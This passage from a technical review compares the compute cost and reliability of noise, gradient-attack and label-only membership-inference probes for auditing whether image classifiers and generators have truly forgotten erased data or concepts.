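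Shi and colleagues' own probe, SAE-Audit, adds a fixed pattern to the erased model's internal activations while it generates a picture. They derive the pattern from how the original model's activations differ between paired prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a dog in the same scene. In the better of two configurations, it restored the erased concept in 40% of cases, compared with 2% for random patterns of the same strength. FGSM has a similar advantage over noise in the linear classifier, although SAE-Audit's pattern comes from the original model and not from a gradient.

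Here too, the probe itself adds information. The pattern could make the erased model draw the concept even when the prompt did not mention it, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much the model itself had retained. They also describe their main results as exploratory because they reused test scenes while developing the method. In those results, the success rate for cats erased with UCE reached 76%. When they fixed the settings in advance and generated new pictures, it was 15% (7 of 48), compared with zero for random patterns. In a separate check by three human raters, 10 of 20 pictures made with the chosen pattern showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 made with a random one.

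## What each probe costs

Most of a probe's compute goes to running the networks, so counting the runs gives a measure that doesn't depend on the computer. The unit is a forward pass, in which a network takes in one image and returns its scores. A gradient also requires a backward pass, which by a common rule of thumb takes as much compute as two forward passes, so one gradient takes three units.

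### One audit in forward passes

For CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues made 100 noisy copies of each of 2,000 forgotten airplane images at each of 11 perturbation sizes, for a total of 2.2 million. Models m and a each label every copy. The table is based on the assumption that the gradient attacks use the same numbers of images, copies and perturbation sizes, and that they compute each copy separately on m.

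| Probe | Making a copy | Labelling it twice | Whole audit | Share of the cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 2 | 4.4 million | 0.3 |
| FGSM | 3 | 2 | 11 million | 0.7 |
| PGD-10 | 30 | 2 | 70 million | 4.5 |
| PGD-100 | 300 | 2 | 664 million | 43 |

Retraining the CIFAR-10 model takes 15.6 million units of compute, for a gradient on each of 38,000 images in each of 137 epochs. The audit can't skip this step because it uses the retrained model to compute the ratio. With retraining included, FGSM takes only a third more compute than noise (26.6 million units against 20.0 million), while PGD-10 still takes about four times as much.

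Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Xuan and Li publish timings. Hsu and colleagues name the rented Amazon machine they used and mention that gradient attacks lengthen unlearning, but not by how much. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) needed 30 minutes to train one ResNet on CIFAR-10. If retraining took that long here, the noise audit would take about 8 minutes, FGSM 21 minutes, PGD-10 a little over two hours and PGD-100 most of a day. These estimates are meaningful only to an order of magnitude, because the networks and machines differ.

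The gap between noise and gradient attacks widens when an audit covers several networks. An auditor can reuse a network's labels for the noisy copies in every comparison, but must rerun a gradient attack for each network it targets. Testing the original model and all nine unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 would take 24 million units with noise and 704 million with PGD-10.

Noise also takes less computation than PGD-10 when measuring how much retrained models differ by chance. With ten retrained models and one unlearned model, noise again takes 24 million units, and the recorded labels are enough to calculate the ratio for every pair. PGD-10 requires attacking all eleven networks and labeling the results with every network, which takes about 990 million units. Training the ten models adds 156 million units in either case.

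### Cheaper designs

Much of the difference in the first table comes from running every attack 100 times. Noise needs many draws because each one is different. FGSM without a random start can produce only nine different images, one for each wrong label, so nine runs are enough. PGD's restarts tend to end at very similar losses, so a few runs may be enough to tell whether an attack succeeds.

| Design, for each image and perturbation size | Units | Whole audit |
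|---|---|---|
| Noise, 100 copies | 200 | 4.4 million |
| Noise, 10 copies | 20 | 0.44 million |
| FGSM, once for each wrong label | 45 | 0.99 million |
| PGD-10, one run | 32 | 0.70 million |
| PGD-10, once for each wrong label | 288 | 6.3 million |
| PGD-100, one run | 302 | 6.6 million |

FGSM now takes less than a quarter of the compute of 100 noisy copies. It computes its gradient at the unaltered photograph, so the gradient doesn't depend on the perturbation size. Reusing one gradient per wrong label for all 11 sizes can therefore reduce the total to 0.45 million. A random start, which Hsu and colleagues include in their printed settings, would prevent this reuse.

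The advantage also depends on the number of labels. At five units of compute per target, FGSM takes as much compute as 100 noisy copies when there are 40 wrong labels. ImageNet-100 has 99 wrong labels, so targeting all of them would take two and a half times as much compute as the noise.

Early stopping can shorten PGD. Each step begins with a forward pass, which shows whether m's label has changed without extra computation. If m mislabels the image after three steps, a stopped attack takes 11 units, including a's label, instead of 32. But stopping early also changes the experiment, because the image has usually moved less far from the original than it would have after ten steps. This makes a more likely to label it correctly, so the ratio falls even though m is the same.

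This problem doesn't arise with UMA, which attacks each network separately and needs only one success per image, but the published algorithm still runs all its steps every time. When Xuan and Li tested image generators, however, they counted the steps up to the first success, with a limit of 100. The attack needed an average of 0.4 to 7 steps, depending on the concept, against an erasure method called FMN. It needed an average of 73 to 96 against AdvUnlearn, which trains the generator to resist such attacks. Early stopping therefore saves most of the steps against weak erasure methods but few against strong ones, where an auditor would most want to search for longer.

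Attacks can also skip part of the backward pass. In training, this pass computes gradients for the weights and for the intermediate values that connect them to the image, and each set takes about as much compute as a forward pass. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients. If the software skips them, each attack gradient takes two units instead of three, which reduces the original audits to 8.8 million units for FGSM, 48 million for PGD-10 and 444 million for PGD-100. Retraining still takes 15.6 million and noise 4.4 million, so the ranking stays the same.

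### How many copies are enough?

If a network labels a share p of an image's noisy copies correctly, the standard error of an estimate from 100 independent copies is

√(p(1 − p)/100).

The error is 5 percentage points when p is 50% and 3 points when p is 90%. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

In the earlier example, where m gave 90 correct labels and a gave 60, the ratio of 1.5 would have a standard error of about 0.13 if the two counts were independent. The actual standard error is usually smaller because both networks label the same copies, so their errors partly cancel. It grows quickly when a is rarely correct. If a's true rate of correct labels is 5%, the standard error of its count is 44% of the count, so the ratio for that image is close to meaningless.

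For the forget set as a whole, 100 copies per image are more than necessary. Pooling the 200,000 copies at one noise level gives a standard error of at most 0.11 points for a network's share. Ten copies per image would give at most 0.35 points, and one copy at most 1.1 points. An auditor who only wants the pooled comparison could use one copy per image, which would take 44,000 units for all 11 levels, a hundredth of the compute for the full noise audit. Counting how many individual images have a ratio above 1 requires the 100 copies.

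These formulas describe the variation that comes from drawing the noise at random. They don't cover differences between training runs, which more copies cannot reduce, and they don't apply to PGD copies that all end at nearly the same point.

### Steps and step size in RUB

Xuan and Li varied the settings of UMA on CIFAR-10 networks that had unlearned a class with SalUn, allowing changes of up to 16/255. With the step size fixed at 1/255, more steps generally made the attack more successful. With the number of steps fixed at 100, the attack worked best at a step size of about 0.7/255 to 1/255. They explain that larger steps led the attack in wrong directions and smaller ones made it converge too slowly.

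The allowed range for a pixel value is 32/255 wide, so an attack with a random start needs 32 steps of 1/255 to cross it. With 100 steps, any step size below 0.32/255 leaves some of the range out of reach. The best step sizes are two to three times that minimum, which gives the attack spare steps to reverse direction when the gradient changes sign.

At ε = 8/255, Hsu and colleagues' step of 2/255 is a quarter of the allowed perturbation, compared with about a twentieth in RUB's best runs. Ten steps that small would not have reached across the range, so a finer attack would also have needed more steps. The two attacks push in different directions on different networks, so RUB's best settings may not work for the other attack. Still, the comparison suggests that PGD-10 with a fixed step is a poor guide to what a longer search would find.

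SalUn's results under UMA varied widely between runs, so the best step size may differ from one unlearned network to the next. Xuan and Li describe the choice of steps as a trade-off between success and computation but don't quantify the computation. Running 100 steps on 2,000 images takes the equivalent of about 0.6 million forward passes per network, a small fraction of the computation needed for retraining. Running UMA once per image is therefore practical even at the setting that looks prohibitive in the first table.

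### What gradient attacks add to RURK's training

RURK needs perturbed copies of images during training. According to Hsu and colleagues, its complexity grows from O(N) to O(N × v) when FGSM or PGD replaces noise, where N is the number of epochs and v is the number of copies per image. This formula omits the number of attack steps. Their comparison of attacks uses v = 1, for which the formula gives no increase, although they report that gradient attacks took longer. The factor v also applies to noise, because v noisy copies need v times as many passes as one.

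The published algorithm pairs each batch of retained images with a batch of forgotten ones and perturbs the latter. For every retained image, training then requires three gradients, or nine units: for the retained image, for a forgotten image and for its perturbed copy. An attack with k steps adds 3k units per copy, so the cost grows in proportion to

N × (6 + 3v(k + 1)),

with k = 0 for noise. On CIFAR-10, two full epochs and one copy per image would cost:

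| Copies made with | Units | Share of the cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 million | 4% |
| FGSM | 0.91 million | 6% |
| PGD-10 | 3.0 million | 19% |
| PGD-100 | 23 million | 150% |

Hsu and colleagues also mention a cap of 200 iterations. If that refers to weight updates, all four compute estimates fall to about a third. Either way, FGSM takes only a third more compute than noise, which is a weak reason to avoid it if it works better. PGD-100 could use up the compute savings that justify unlearning.

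The forget set is small, so each forgotten airplane image is used about 19 times per epoch, and the algorithm searches for a new perturbation each time. Reusing each perturbation for several updates would avoid most of these searches, but the updated network might no longer correctly classify the perturbed copies it is trained on.

### Auditors who see only labels

An outside auditor without access to the weights can still use noise, with one query for each noisy copy of an image. Hsu and colleagues used 100 copies at each of 11 noise levels, which would take 1,100 queries per image.

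Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of noise with a more directed search in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, where they tried to identify a network's training images from its predicted labels alone. They assumed that training images lie further from the network's decision boundary than other images, and they estimated that distance in two ways. The noise attack counts how many noisy copies of an image the network labels correctly. The boundary attack uses HopSkipJump, which starts from an image with a different label and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

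On CIFAR-10 networks trained with 2,500 images, the better choice depended on the budget:

- With fewer than 300 queries per image, noise did better than the other label-only attacks.
- At about 2,500 queries, the boundary attack matched a gradient attack with full access to the network.
- At about 12,500 queries, a combination of the boundary attack with shifted copies of the image did best.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues put the price of the boundary attack at about $0.25 per image, based on 10 cents per 1,000 queries. At that query price, auditing 2,000 images with noise would cost $220 for the queries to m, compared with $500 for the boundary attack. Running the boundary attack on both m and a takes 10 million forward passes, slightly less than the full FGSM audit, and needs no gradients.

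On CIFAR-100, the boundary attack correctly classified 88.0% of images as members or non-members of the training set, only 4.5 percentage points more than treating every mislabelled image as a non-member, which took one query. These networks had also overfitted their small training sets, which makes membership easier to detect. The more lasting result is that a company can't conceal this kind of leftover information by withholding or blurring its model's confidence scores. MemGuard, a defence that distorts a network's scores but leaves its labels alone, reduced a score-based attack on shopping data to chance, while the noise attack stayed at 87.4% accuracy.

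### Fewer queries since 2021

HopSkipJump's result depends on its random starting image. In *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, Xu (2023) found that the usual version missed the shortest distance for more than half of the images and could give opposite answers for the same image. A short run from one random start is therefore risky. Xu solved the problem for almost all images by trying every possible label in the first few iterations, then continuing with the closest.

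Later methods use fewer queries per image, usually by moving the work elsewhere. The figures in the first three rows come from the survey of earlier attacks in *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026), and the last row is that paper's own method.

| Method | Queries per image | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Improved boundary attack | About 10–50 | Train similar ("shadow") networks |
| OSLO | 1 | Train substitute networks, with 25,000 images for CIFAR |
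| LoMime | 0 | Up to a million queries to copy the network |
| XposedMIA | 1 | 30–100 images known to be inside or outside the training set |

LoMime's million queries for 2,000 images still amount to 500 per image. XposedMIA works only if the service explains its decisions. Some explanations are a slightly changed input that would have received another label, and its distance from the original input indicates how far the original is from the decision boundary. The provider's software finds the changed input, so the attacker needs just one request. Hamdache and colleagues report success rates of up to 0.95.

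A simpler method is to measure the distance to the decision boundary in one chosen direction, which takes fewer queries than searching for the shortest distance. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) does this by moving each image towards a fixed reference point until its predicted label changes. Like noise, this method can miss a nearby boundary in another direction.

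Xue and colleagues count the iterations an attack needs to change an image's label, instead of measuring distance. If it needs enough iterations, they treat the image as a training image. They use PGD when they have full access to the model, SimBA when they can see only its scores, and HopSkipJump when they can see only its labels. They report results as area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Across four network designs and three image collections, counting HopSkipJump's iterations scored on average only 0.6 points higher than measuring the distance it found. With PGD the advantage was 2.6 points, mostly from CIFAR-100.

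Reading the loss on the unaltered image takes one forward pass, and it scored only 1.8 points lower on average than PGD with up to 50 steps. For ordinary membership inference, PGD may add very little despite using up to 150 times as much compute.

The number of PGD steps doesn't measure distance alone. Xue and colleagues allowed changes of up to 3/255 with steps of 0.001, so 24 steps in a constant direction cross the whole allowed range. Higher counts must come from changes of direction.

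In the reported timings, attacks that work without gradients were much slower. Attacking one image took 33 milliseconds with PGD, which uses gradients, compared with 710 for SimBA and 3,767 for HopSkipJump, which don't. Each figure comes from a different network and image collection, and the HopSkipJump images were larger, so the factor of more than 100 between PGD and HopSkipJump is only a rough guide. At these rates, 2,000 images would take about a minute with PGD and two hours with HopSkipJump.

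### From training images to forgotten ones

The query counts should carry over to unlearned models, since finding a decision boundary takes about the same effort however the network was trained. The success rates don't carry over, because these attacks distinguish images a network trained on from images it never saw, and an unlearned model did train on the forgotten images before it was changed to forget them.

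The signal can even reverse direction. A membership attack usually treats a label that stays stable under noise as a sign that the image was in the training data, but RURK recognised noisy copies of forgotten airplanes less often than the retrained model did. A threshold tuned on ordinary networks would classify those airplanes as unseen. Hamdache and colleagues used calibration images to set both the direction and the threshold. To do this for an unlearned model, an attacker would need either examples of deleted images or a network they had trained and unlearned themselves.

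False alarms are another obstacle for an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that tests usually assume equal numbers of members and non-members, but members may be rare in practice. Suppose a company deleted 100 of 10,000 photographs, and an attack flags 60% of the deleted ones and 5% of the others. It flags 60 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 11% of the flagged photographs were actually deleted. An auditor who knows the forget set and has a retrained model avoids this problem by comparing the two networks on known images.

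That auditor can also work without m's gradients. OSLO computes its perturbations on substitute networks and sends the target a single finished image. The auditor could use the retrained model, a, as the substitute, running FGSM or PGD on it and querying m only for labels. The attack would then affect a more than m and tend to push the ratio above 1, the opposite of the imbalance in Hsu and colleagues' experiments.

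Class unlearning needs a different search. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set the distance to zero for any image that the network mislabels, so every forgotten airplane that m fails to recognise would get the same value. The informative distance is from such an image to the nearest altered copy that m does call an airplane. A short distance may indicate earlier training, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. HopSkipJump could search for that copy, but it has to start from an image that m already labels "airplane". For a properly retrained model there may be no such image. If so, the auditor would use up the whole budget without obtaining a distance.

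For sample unlearning, an auditor with access to the weights could use an iteration count instead. The auditor attacks m and a separately, records how many steps each withstands and compares the counts image by image. For 2,000 images, one run of at most 50 steps on each network takes at most 0.6 million units of compute, about a seventh of what the noise audit takes. Xue and colleagues tested their count only on ordinarily trained networks, so it is still unknown whether it can separate an unlearned model from a retrained one.
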